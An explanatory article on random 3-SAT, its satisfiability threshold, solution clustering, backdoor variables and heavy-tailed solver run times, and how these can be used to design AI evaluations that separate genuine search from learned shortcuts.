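# Using Problem Hardness to Tell Search from Learned Shortcuts in AI Evaluations

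## What separates search from a learned shortcut, and why can a score not show which was used?

Researchers often test AI systems on logic problems and puzzles and report the share of right answers. A system can reach a right answer by search, which means trying a choice, working out what follows, and undoing the choice if it leads to a contradiction. It can also use a learned shortcut, a rule that gives right answers because of how the test's makers sampled the problems and fails on problems sampled differently. Computer science has a large body of theory about which problems take a lot of search, and several research groups have used it to build tests on which shortcuts should do badly.

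Much of that theory concerns a single problem, Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance (one specific case of the problem) is a formula whose variables can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", and the formula joins clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Researchers label these outcomes SAT and UNSAT, so "SAT" names both the problem and one of its answers. In 3-SAT, every clause has three literals. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave language models such formulas reworded as restaurant-ordering problems. Each clause is a guest, who is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out a dish they dislike, and the task is to please every guest.

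### Solving a small formula by search

Take four variables, a, b, c and d, and five clauses:

- not a, or not b, or c
- not a, or not b, or d
- not b, or not c, or not d
- not a, or b, or not c
- b, or c, or d

Four variables allow 16 assignments, few enough to try one by one, but forty allow about a trillion. The classic way to avoid trying most of them is DPLL, a 1962 procedure named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. DPLL sets one variable, then performs unit propagation, which looks for clauses in which every literal but one has become false. The remaining literal must be true, and setting it may force others in turn.

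DPLL first sets a to true. No clause is down to a single literal yet, so it has to choose again, and it sets b to true. Now "not a, or not b, or c" forces c to be true, and "not a, or not b, or d" forces d to be true. But with b, c and d all true, the clause "not b, or not c, or not d" fails. DPLL goes back to its last choice, erases what followed from it, and sets b to false. The clause "not a, or b, or not c" then forces c to be false. With b and c both false, "b, or c, or d" forces d to be true, and all five clauses hold.

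The assignment (a true, b false, c false, d true) is a witness, which is a solution that anyone can check quickly without knowing how DPLL found it. Here, checking it takes one read through the clauses. If both values of b had failed, DPLL would have gone back further and set a to false. If every branch had ended in a contradiction, the verdict would have been UNSAT, and there would be no witness, only the record of the failed branches.

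Most modern solvers refine DPLL into conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that forbids the combination. In the example, the choices for a and b caused the contradiction, so the solver would add "not a, or not b". In a large formula, that clause can keep the solver from repeating the same mistake in thousands of other branches. CDCL solvers also usually jump back over several choices at once, restart, and use rules of thumb to pick the next variable (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*).

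### The same score without any search

Suppose a second system divides the number of clauses by the number of variables (the clause density, covered in the next section) and answers "satisfiable" if the result is below 4, without ever reading a literal. Both systems take a test of 200 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables each, half with 100 clauses and half with 400.

The formulas with 100 clauses almost always have a solution, because so few constraints are easy to satisfy together, while those with 400 almost never do. A three-literal clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so any given assignment satisfies 400 random clauses with probability (7/8)⁴⁰⁰. With 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, the expected number of solutions per formula is below 10⁻⁸. DPLL scores 200 out of 200, and the clause counter almost certainly does too.

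Verdict accuracy, the share of correct SAT or UNSAT answers, is therefore identical for a system that searches and a system that counts. A larger test built the same way would not help, because counting would still give the right answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in machine learning with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have classified these pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules would get the same score on test pictures made the same way. When the objects were moved, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had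 learned position. The paper also recounts a story about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

Changing the test exposes the clause counter just as easily. Suppose we choose three variables from one of the 100-clause formulas and add the eight clauses that contain those three with every possible combination of negations. Each of the eight possible settings of the three variables violates one of these clauses, so the formula is now UNSAT. Its clause density has risen only from 2 to 2.16, so the counter still answers "satisfiable".

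Zhang, Chen and Chen tested 12 language models, including GPT-5 and o1, and found that models could score well on the usual measures while tending to call every formula satisfiable.

Asking for a witness is a second way to catch the clause counter. Deciding whether a solution exists is a different task from producing one, but a perfect decider could do both by fixing one variable at a time. It would set a to true and check whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If so, it would keep that value; otherwise it would switch a to false. It would then move on to b. With this procedure, the clause counter accepts true for a, b and c in turn on the five-clause formula above. This leaves the clauses "d" and "not d". The counter still classifies these two clauses in one variable as satisfiable, although no value of d satisfies both.

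Hazra and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, accurately recognised satisfiable formulas but often could not find a satisfying assignment for the harder ones. Such an assignment, or witness, is also much harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict when solutions are rare. A coin toss gets half of all verdicts right, whereas the chance that a random assignment works is the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. For the small formula above, that share is 7 in 16, so asking for a witness does little to rule out guessing.

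### Regularities that belong to the problem

The clause counter's shortcut might survive even a more carefully sampled test. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to think so. The study used BERT, an older language model, and puzzles much simpler than 3-SAT. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice ("Alice is smart"), some rules (if smart and cautious, then sad), and a query, and the model has to decide whether the query follows. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction. This network solved every puzzle that needed up to ten steps, so the architecture can represent the correct procedure.

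They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles from two samplers. The rules-first sampler drew facts and rules at random and computed the answers. The answers-first sampler decided which statements should be true and then drew facts and rules that agreed. Either sampler could in principle produce every puzzle in the space. A model trained on rules-first puzzles scored at least 95.5% on new rules-first puzzles, whatever the number of steps, but 57.3% on six-step answers-first puzzles. A model trained on answers-first puzzles scored 53.0% on rules-first puzzles with only two steps. Training on both kinds gave near-perfect scores on both, but accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% when the answers-first sampler was slightly adjusted.

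Part of the explanation is that the number of rules alone predicts the answer. Among the rules-first puzzles, those with more than 40 rules had the answer "true" well over half the time. An extra rule can make more statements provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so having many rules will correlate with "true" in almost any collection, not just one from this sampler, unless it was built to avoid this. Zhang, Li and colleagues could rebalance their data to remove this correlation, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all together is computationally infeasible.

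A system can answer without search and still not rely on a correlation of this sort. In 2-SAT, every clause has two literals, and a clause such as "a or b" means that if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. If all these implications are drawn as arrows, the formula is UNSAT exactly when, for some variable, a chain of arrows leads from "true" to "false" and another leads back. A program can check this in time proportional to the length of the formula, without ever undoing a choice. This structural trick is sound because it gives the right answer on every 2-SAT formula, however the formula was made or sampled. The step-by-step deduction in the hand-built BERT is sound in the same way. So a model that solves 2-SAT without backtracking may be using a sound method, and a test of search needs problems for which no such trick is known.

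A system can also combine search with learned knowledge. In the worked example, a system with a good sense of which value to try first would have set b to false and met no contradiction. CDCL solvers use rules of thumb to make this choice, and some of the planning systems described later use a neural network to guide the search. In DPLL, a bad guess can slow the search but can't make the answer wrong, because the procedure backtracks whenever a guess fails. Good guesses can eliminate backtracking on a satisfiable formula but can only reduce it on an unsatisfiable one, where every branch must fail before the procedure can report that no solution exists. For most systems of interest, the useful questions are therefore how much they search on a given instance and whether their answers stay correct when their guesses are poor.

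### Hard problems and hard instances

Complexity theory sorts general problems by the resources needed to solve them as instances grow. P is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as 2-SAT, that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness that a program can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore put all of NP in P. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In late November 2026, after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture, the complexity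 theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, because a program can try one assignment after another and reuse the same memory for each. Some puzzles are PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Their shortest solutions can be exponentially long, so even writing down a witness may take too long.

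All of these results describe the worst-case instances at each size, as size grows without limit. They imply nothing about how hard any single formula is, because either a program that always prints "SAT" or one that always prints "UNSAT" will answer it correctly. A lookup table can answer any finite set of formulas without reasoning, and a model trained on a benchmark's answers may contain something like that table.

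A result from October 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. Since 1999, theorists had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion. The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than n. The algorithms do not settle P versus NP, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as Travelling Salesman.

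OpenAI's algorithm overturned a central belief about the hardness of 3-SAT, but it does not make formulas of practical size, including any that might appear in a test, easier to solve. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the algorithm simply tries every assignment on formulas below 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

Anyone who calls a test item hard has to say in what sense. One option is to give a rule for generating instances of any size and show how the work grows with size. The other is to name an algorithm and report its effort on the particular instance, such as the number of contradictions a given CDCL solver runs into (its conflict count). Instances that are hard by either measure may not be hard for a language model.

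The distinction matters because people use test scores to predict what a system will do elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. A procedure like DPLL works from the clauses alone, so given enough time, it can handle any problem that can be expressed as clauses, including scheduling and planning. Easy tests can also lead people to underestimate a system. If a simple rule solves every item, a system that can search doesn't need to, so its score won't show that ability.

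## Where do random satisfiability problems become hard?

A test of search needs formulas that take a lot of searching to solve, but most formulas take little. By 1990, researchers knew that typical instances of many NP-complete problems were easy to solve. Some had described graph colouring (giving connected nodes of a network different colours from a small set) as almost always easy. To find the hard instances, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, generated random instances of graph colouring, satisfiability and two route-finding problems. They varied one property at a time, such as the average number of connections per node, and measured how much work a backtracking search did. The work was light at both ends of the range and rose steeply in between. For colouring and satisfiability, it peaked about where the chance that a solution exists dropped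 from nearly one to nearly zero. Earlier samples of graphs had mostly missed that narrow region.

A year later, *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) reported large-scale experiments on satisfiability alone. It showed that random formulas can be hard with the right sampler and settings. The standard random 3-SAT model fixes the number of variables, n, and the number of clauses, m. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. Clause density, α = m/n, is the most important setting. Mitchell and colleagues' solver, a relative of DPLL, needed the most computation at a density of about 4.3 and less on either side. Crawford and Auton (1996) plotted the share of satisfiable formulas and the difficulty for 200 variables, and found no hard problems at low densities.

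### Counting the expected solutions

A short calculation gives a rough idea of where solutions run out. As in the earlier example with 400 clauses, each of the 2^n assignments satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m, so the expected number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^m = [2 × (7/8)^α]^n.

The quantity in square brackets equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. At higher densities, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability that a formula has any solution can't exceed this expected number, because every satisfiable formula has at least one solution. Almost all large formulas with a density above 5.19 are therefore UNSAT.

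A large expected number of solutions, however, does not mean that a formula probably has one. With 20 variables and 85 clauses, a density of 4.25, the expected number is 1,048,576 × (7/8)^85, or about 12. If solutions occurred independently, only about one formula in 230,000 would have none. In fact a large minority have none, and adding a few more clauses raises the share to about half. SATLIB's *Benchmark Problems*, a public library of test formulas, includes a 20-variable set from the transition region with 91 clauses per formula, for which the expected number is still 5.5.

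The average number of solutions is misleading because solutions cluster. Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses, and we flip the value of one variable. The flip violates a clause only if that variable's literal was the only true one in the clause. Each clause contains the variable with probability 3/20, and if it does, the variable's literal is the only true one with probability 1/7. The flipped assignment therefore still satisfies all 85 clauses with probability (1 − 3/140)^85, or about 0.16. With 20 variables to flip, a solution has on average about three other solutions one flip away, and each of these can have neighbouring solutions of its own. Some formulas therefore have dozens of solutions, which raises the average even though many formulas have none.

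In larger formulas the gap between the average and the typical case is enormous. For 200 variables:

| Clauses | Density | Expected solutions | Formulas with a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 10³⁷ | nearly all |
| 854 | 4.27 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | about half |
| 1,000 | 5 | 164 | almost none |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | almost none |

### What is proved about the threshold

In experiments, the share of satisfiable formulas drops near a density of 4.27, and the drop becomes steeper as n grows. Physicists derived a more precise figure, about 4.267, using the cavity method, a technique from the study of disordered magnets. The method has a good record, but it is a heuristic, so its results are not proofs.

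Mathematicians took decades to establish that there is a fixed threshold. In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the transition is sharp, meaning that the range of densities over which the probability of satisfiability falls from, say, 90% to 10% shrinks to nothing as n grows. His proof left open whether the location of the drop settles down or keeps shifting with n. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that for clauses with k literals, when k is large enough, it settles exactly where the physicists had predicted. Their proof does not cover 3-SAT. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) recounts how Gaia Carenini, and shortly afterwards OpenAI, proved in 2026 that a fixed threshold exists for every k of three or more.

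The existence proofs do not give the threshold's value for 3-SAT, so 4.267 is still a prediction. The rigorous upper bound has come down from 5.19 in several steps, and Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, brought it to within about 0.001 of the prediction with a computer-checked proof. The lower bound is only 3.52. It comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions, so below that density a fast algorithm almost always finds a solution to a large formula.

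One idea in OpenAI's proof also helps explain why the drop is so sudden. Suppose we add random clauses one at a time until the formula becomes UNSAT. At each stage, the variables that take the same value in every remaining solution form the formula's backbone (Gamarnik calls them frozen). A new clause can make a satisfiable formula UNSAT only if all three of its variables are in the backbone and each literal requires the opposite of its variable's fixed value. If f of the n variables are in the backbone, the chance of this is about (f/2n)³. The chance is zero when there is no backbone and 1/64 when half the variables are in it, at which point the formula is unlikely to stay satisfiable for more than another couple of hundred clauses.

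### Why the effort peaks

At low density, solutions are so plentiful that a solver can make many careless choices and still find one. At high density, there is usually no solution. The solver then has to rule out every branch, but each branch fails quickly.

How quickly a search reaches a contradiction depends on the two-literal clauses it creates. When DPLL sets a variable, it can drop the clauses this makes true and remove the variable's false literal from other clauses. Three-literal clauses then become two-literal ones, which accumulate. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) notes that Chvátal and Reed and, independently, Goerdt proved that random 2-SAT has a threshold at a density of exactly 1. Therefore, once the two-literal clauses outnumber the unset variables, the branch almost certainly has no solution, and unit propagation tends to reach a contradiction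 soon.

We can estimate when this happens by assuming that a solver has set a fraction x of the variables, in random order and without regard to the clauses. A clause has exactly one of its three variables among those set with probability 3x(1 − x)², and half the time that literal is false. Dividing by the share of variables still free gives a two-literal density of (3/2)αx(1 − x). In a formula with 200 variables, the two-literal density passes 1 after about 14 variables are set if the formula's density α is 10, and after about 39 if α is 4.27. If α is below 8/3, it never passes 1. Propagation sets many of these variables without any choice by the solver, and real solvers choose their variables more cleverly, so their search trees are much smaller than 2³⁹, but the trend is the same. Near the threshold, a solver has to go deep into a wrong branch before it fails, and few or no branches lead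 to a solution.

Above the threshold, effort falls as density rises for a fixed number of variables, n. But at any fixed density above the threshold, the work of showing that a formula is UNSAT still grows exponentially with n, though more slowly at higher densities.

Demopoulos, San Miguel Aguirre and colleagues measured solving times and found that the density at which they start to grow exponentially with n also depends on the solver, and can be well below the satisfiability threshold. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions in random 3-SAT and other kinds of satisfiability problem where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. Cheeseman and colleagues reported that finding a circuit that visits every node of a graph once could take exponential time well away from the transition. A density near 4.27 is a good place to look for hard formulas, but it doesn't guarantee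 that any particular formula is hard.

### How solutions split into clusters

Cheeseman and colleagues found that, on the hardest graphs, their colouring algorithm often built a nearly complete colouring before failing, and sometimes had to go all the way back to its first choice. They attributed this to many near-solutions that were very different from one another.

Six clauses are enough to show the effect. There are eight possible clauses containing a, b and c, one for each combination of negations. Removing "a, or b, or c" and "not a, or not b, or not c" leaves six, which are satisfied only when all three variables are true or all three are false. Each of the other six assignments violates just one clause, so it looks almost right. If a solver makes a true, as in the first solution, and b false, as in the second, no value of c will satisfy all six clauses. The solver also can't get from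 one solution to the other by changing one variable at a time without violating a clause on the way.

Something similar happens on a large scale in random formulas. At low density, nearly all solutions belong to one connected mass, and you can get from any of them to any other by changing a few variables at a time. As the density rises, the mass breaks into clusters. Solutions in the same cluster are still close together, but moving to another cluster means changing a sizeable share of the variables at once. For random 3-SAT, physicists calculate that clustering starts at a density of about 3.86, well below the density at which solutions disappear.

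Clustering may make search hard, though a problem with clusters can still be easy. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) summarises the evidence for a link, most of which concerns wide clauses. Mathematicians have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail at densities below the satisfiability threshold. This motivates the conjecture, still unproved, that as clauses get wider, every polynomial-time search method starts to fail at about the density where clusters form.

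### Thresholds in easy problems

Cheeseman and colleagues suspected that this kind of transition was characteristic of NP-complete problems, and conjectured that problems in P either have no transition or have one only at some fixed, small size. They reported finding none in 2-SAT. Proofs that the 2-SAT threshold is at density 1 refute the conjecture. Large random 2-SAT formulas switch from SAT to UNSAT just as 3-SAT formulas do, yet following the chains of implications described earlier decides each one in linear time. A test builder who samples 2-SAT formulas around their threshold therefore gets a mix of SAT and UNSAT formulas that can be told apart without search.

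Parity equations are a more troublesome case. Each equation fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and keeping only the remainder after division by 2, a small system might be:

- a + b + c = 1
- a + b + d = 0
- c + d = 0

Adding the first two equations cancels a and b and leaves c + d = 1, which contradicts the third. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, does this systematically in at most about n³ steps. It works on random systems with three variables per equation even though these also have a sharp threshold, at about 0.918 equations per variable, and their solutions split into clusters before the systems reach it.

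Anyone can rewrite such a system as a 3-SAT formula, with four clauses for each equation. A DPLL-style solver that works only on the clauses may need exponentially many steps, although the problem is still easy for anyone who recognises the equations. A high conflict count would not show that a language model had to search, because the model might have recognised the equations and eliminated variables. Elimination works on every such system, so it is a sound method and not a learned shortcut, but a builder who wanted to measure search would not have measured it.

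### Small formulas

All statements about the threshold describe what happens as n grows. With 10 variables, there are only 1,024 assignments and a formula near the threshold has about 43 clauses, so a program that checks every clause against every assignment needs at most 44,032 checks. A density of 4.3 therefore doesn't make such a formula hard in the sense that applies to much larger ones. Trying all 1,024 assignments may still be a long job for a person or a language model working on paper, but it would be equally long at any other density.

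The transition is also more gradual and shifted at small sizes. SATLIB uses 91 clauses for 20 variables, a density of 4.55 rather than 4.27. A test builder who wants equal numbers of SAT and UNSAT formulas at 20 variables therefore has to measure the share of satisfiable formulas at that size instead of relying on the textbook figure. Theory offers little help because its bounds on the transition's width contain unknown constants. Carenini (2026), in *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT*, proved that the transition spans at most on the order of n/log n clauses, the first improvement in more than 25 years. The later proof that Gamarnik explains tightens this to about n^(5/6) for 3-SAT. As a fraction of n, even that bound shrinks only by a factor of about 1.5 when the number of variables increases tenfold.

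### Density as a shortcut

Away from the threshold, density alone is usually enough to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, which is why the clause counter in the previous section did so well. Suppose a test spreads its formulas evenly over densities from 2 to 8, and the transition takes up a tenth of that range. A rule that predicts SAT below the midpoint of the transition and UNSAT above it is almost always right outside the transition and right at least half the time inside it, so it scores 95% or more. The rule is more accurate on larger formulas because the transition is narrower.

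The same rule is close to 100% accurate at density 2, about 50% at the threshold, and close to 100% again at density 8. A solver's easy-hard-easy curve measures effort, and a complete solver like DPLL gives the right answer at every density if it has enough time. Researchers who plot a language model's verdict accuracy against density, as several groups have done, could easily mistake a dip like the rule's for that curve. Accuracy can dip at the threshold because a system searches and runs out of space before finishing, or because it only counts clauses and variables. Distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond the verdicts, such as whether the system can produce a satisfying assignment when one exists.

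The obvious fix is to give every formula the same number of variables and clauses. SATLIB's *Uniform Random-3-SAT* sets come close to this. For each size, they contain formulas sampled from the transition region without a built-in solution, then sorted into a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable set. If a test draws equally from a satisfiable and an unsatisfiable set with the same numbers of variables and clauses, guessing from the clause count is no better than chance. Other features of the formulas may still correlate with the answer, as Zhang, Li and colleagues found when they rebalanced their logic puzzles. Two formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses can also require very different amounts of search.

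## Why can two problems of the same size differ so much in difficulty?

By 2003, SAT solvers could solve some planning and hardware-checking formulas with up to a million variables, but could still fail on random 3-SAT formulas with a few hundred. To explain this, Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, suggested that in many practical formulas, most of the difficulty comes from a small group of variables. Once a solver has set these correctly, it can solve the rest quickly. They called such a group a backdoor, a term unrelated to the hidden triggers that attackers plant in neural networks.

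### Backdoors, strong backdoors and backbones

Whether the rest follows quickly depends on the method used to finish the job. Williams and colleagues call this method the sub-solver and require four things of it:

- It either declines a formula or gives the correct verdict, with a solution if there is one.
- It runs in polynomial time.
- It recognises that a formula with no clauses left is satisfiable and that one with a violated clause is not.
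- If it can decide a formula, it can still decide it after any variable has a value.

One such method is unit propagation, repeated until it forces no more assignments. Another is the 2-SAT procedure described earlier, which follows chains of implications and gives no answer if the formula has a clause of more than two literals.

A set of variables is a backdoor if at least one way of setting them lets the sub-solver find a solution to the remaining formula. It is a strong backdoor if, for every way of setting them, the sub-solver can determine whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula can have only strong backdoors.

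The five-clause formula from the first section has both kinds of backdoor. With unit propagation as the sub-solver, setting a to true and b to false forces the other two variables and solves the formula, so {a, b} is a backdoor. It isn't a strong one, because setting a to false and b to true leaves the clause "not c, or not d", which forces nothing. The set {b, c} is a strong backdoor, because propagation finishes after all four settings of b and c. If both are true, for instance, the third clause forces d to be false, and the second then forces a to be false.

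The variable b alone is a strong backdoor when the sub-solver is the 2-SAT procedure, because b appears in every clause and setting it to either value satisfies some clauses and shortens the others to two literals. The size of a backdoor therefore depends on the sub-solver. *Backdoors into Heterogeneous Classes of SAT and CSP* (Gaspers, Misra and colleagues, 2014) describes formulas in which one variable is enough if the sub-solver can use either of two easy methods, but the backdoor grows with the formula if the sub-solver has only one of them.

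The backbone (the variables with the same value in every solution), by contrast, depends only on the formula. The five-clause formula has an empty backbone, because each variable is true in some of its seven solutions and false in others, yet it has several backdoors. A solver has to set every backbone variable correctly, but setting the variables in one backdoor correctly is enough. *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability* (Kilby, Slaney and colleagues, 2005) found little overlap between the two sets in satisfiable random formulas with 100 variables. The backbones contained about 54 variables on average. About ten literals per formula appeared in the smallest backdoors found, and fewer than three of those were in the backbone.

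### Backdoors in practical formulas

Williams and colleagues modified a solver called Satz-rand to record which variables it chose and the fewest it had to set before simplification alone found a solution. Such a set of variables is called a backdoor, and smaller ones than the solver found may exist. The last column below gives the number of ways to set the backdoor variables.

| Formula | Variables | Clauses | Backdoor | Settings |
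|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistics.d | 6,783 | 437,431 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 3bitadd_32 | 8,704 | 32,316 | 53 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 26,087 | 23 | 8.4 million |
| qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 8,523 | 14 | 16,384 |
| qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 10,658 | 15 | 32,768 |

Logistics.d is a problem of moving packages between cities by truck and plane. Anyone who knew its 12 backdoor variables would need to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 settings, instead of up to 2⁶⁷⁸³ for all the variables.

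A backdoor can be a tiny share of a formula's variables and still be too large to be useful. The formula 3bitadd_32 encodes the problem of finding a circuit that adds three-bit numbers with 32 gates. Its backdoor has 53 variables, only 0.6% of the total, but trying all 2⁵³ settings at a million per second would take almost 300 years. Chivilikhin, Pavlenko and Semenov (2023), in *Decomposing Hard SAT Instances with Metaheuristic Optimization*, mention an extreme case, a formula for inverting the cryptographic function SHA-256. It has 49,098 variables and a strong backdoor of 512, about 1% of them, which are the bits of the unknown input. No computer could go through all 2⁵¹² settings.

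### The cost of finding a backdoor

A solver doesn't normally know where the backdoor is, and there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783. Williams and colleagues analysed three strategies, counting the time each spends searching for the backdoor. We can compare them on a formula with 100 variables and a backdoor of ten.

The most direct way to find a backdoor is to try each variable alone, then every pair, and so on, testing all possible settings of each set. For a backdoor of ten variables out of 100, the worst case is about 2 × 10¹⁶ tests (1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten, with 1,024 settings each), compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment of all 100 variables. In general, this strategy is exponentially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments if the backdoor has fewer than about n/4.4 variables.

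Choosing sets at random works better, provided the sets are larger than the backdoor. In the example, the best size is about 20. A random set of 20 contains all ten backdoor variables about once in 94 million attempts, and each attempt covers about a million settings, so the expected total is about 10¹⁴ settings. This is faster because each set of 20 contains 184,756 different sets of ten, all tested at once. The ten extra variables do no harm because of the fourth condition on sub-solvers. The strategy is faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings for backdoors of up to about n/2.4 variables.

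The last strategy uses a rule of thumb to choose variables, as real solvers do. Suppose the rule picks a backdoor variable half the time, and the solver then gives it the right value half the time. Each step succeeds with probability 1/4, so the probability of ten good steps in a row is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A solver that gives up quickly and restarts would need about a million short runs on average.

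If the backdoor has a fixed size, all three strategies take polynomial time. If its size grows in proportion to log n, trying every set takes (n/√log n)^O(log n) time and trying random sets takes (n/log n)^O(log n), both of which grow faster than any polynomial. Using a rule of thumb that succeeds at a constant rate still takes polynomial time. In the example, each run succeeds with probability 1/4^k for a backdoor of size k, so if k = log₂ n, the expected number of runs is 4^k = n².

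The survey *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) separates finding a backdoor from using it. How hard it is to find one depends on the sub-solver. If the formula is in 3-SAT and the sub-solver handles 2-SAT, a strong backdoor must include at least one variable from every clause, because any clause it missed would still have three literals. An algorithm can therefore take any clause, guess which of its variables is in the backdoor, drop all clauses containing that variable, and repeat. For a backdoor of size k, there are at most 3^k sequences of guesses, however long the formula is. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) reports that an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in k is unlikely to exist when the sub-solver is unit propagation.

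### Backdoors in random formulas

Random 3-SAT formulas seem to lack small backdoors. Gomes and Walsh report that their backdoors appear to contain roughly 30% of the variables. In a formula with 200 variables, the backdoor would have 60, which can be set in about 10¹⁸ ways. Gomes and Walsh suggest that the size of these backdoors may be why DPLL-based solvers had made little progress on hard random formulas.

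In *Hidden Structure in Unsatisfiable Random 3-SAT*, Lynce and Marques-Silva (2004) found that strong backdoors in unsatisfiable random formulas were larger near the satisfiability threshold and shrank as density rose. They used a very weak sub-solver, which only checks whether some clause is violated, and estimated backdoor size by counting the variables in a subset of clauses that can't all be satisfied together. Because backdoor size changes with density in ordinary random samples, a test that varies only density can't separate their effects.

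Small formulas can have very small backdoors. Kilby and colleagues measured backdoors in satisfiable formulas from SATLIB's transition region, using the solver Satz's simplification as the sub-solver. The smallest backdoors they found averaged 0.76 variables in formulas with 20 variables, 1.6 in those with 50 and 4.6 in those with 100. Satz solved 275 of the 1,000 formulas with 20 variables without making any choices. A test that uses formulas this small near the threshold may therefore require very little search from a system that simplifies as well as Satz does.

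### Why one formula can be both fast and slow

Difficulty can also vary enormously between runs of the same solver on the same problem. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) made backtracking solvers choose at random whenever their rules ranked several options about equally. One problem was to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which each of 11 symbols appears once in every row and column, with 30% of the cells already filled. Over 10,000 runs, the median was one backtrack, but 0.5% of runs were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks, which is enough to add at least 500 to the average. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found one after a million.

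Gomes and colleagues found that the chance of a run needing more than x backtracks falls roughly as x^(−α). The distribution is heavy-tailed if α is below 2. For the Latin square, α was about 0.47, so runs needing more than 100x backtracks were less than nine times rarer than runs needing more than x. The mean of such a distribution is infinite when α is 1 or less, and all eight of their estimates of α were below 1. A real search tree is finite, so the true mean is finite too, but the measured average keeps jumping as more runs are added.

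Backdoors help explain this. If a solver happens to set the backdoor variables correctly at the start, it finishes almost at once. If it makes an early mistake, it can spend exponential time trying combinations of other variables in a part of the tree that contains no solution. Williams and colleagues proved that if the backdoor is small enough and the rule for choosing variables succeeds at a constant rate, the run times have a tail at least this heavy.

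The remedy is to stop after a fixed number of backtracks and start again with new random choices. Gomes and colleagues tried different cutoffs on logistics.d, which they list with 2,160 variables instead of 6,783:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Share of runs that succeed | Mean backtracks to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00003 | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.0016 | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.009 | 1,861 |
| 32 | 0.014 | 2,405 |
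| 250 | 0.018 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 0.32 | 307,550 |

With a cutoff of 16 backtracks, a run succeeds with probability 0.009, so the solver needs about 111 runs. That is about 1,780 backtracks in total, close to the measured mean. Raising the cutoff to 250 only doubles the success rate, but each failed run then uses more than 15 times as many backtracks. Restarts reduced the solving time for logistics.d from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. For the adder circuit with 32 gates, the original solver found no solution in 24 hours, while the version with restarts took 165 seconds on average.

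Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems, where every branch has to fail. Gomes and Walsh describe how the heavy tail also disappears in random constraint problems as they approach the transition, and nearly all runs become long.

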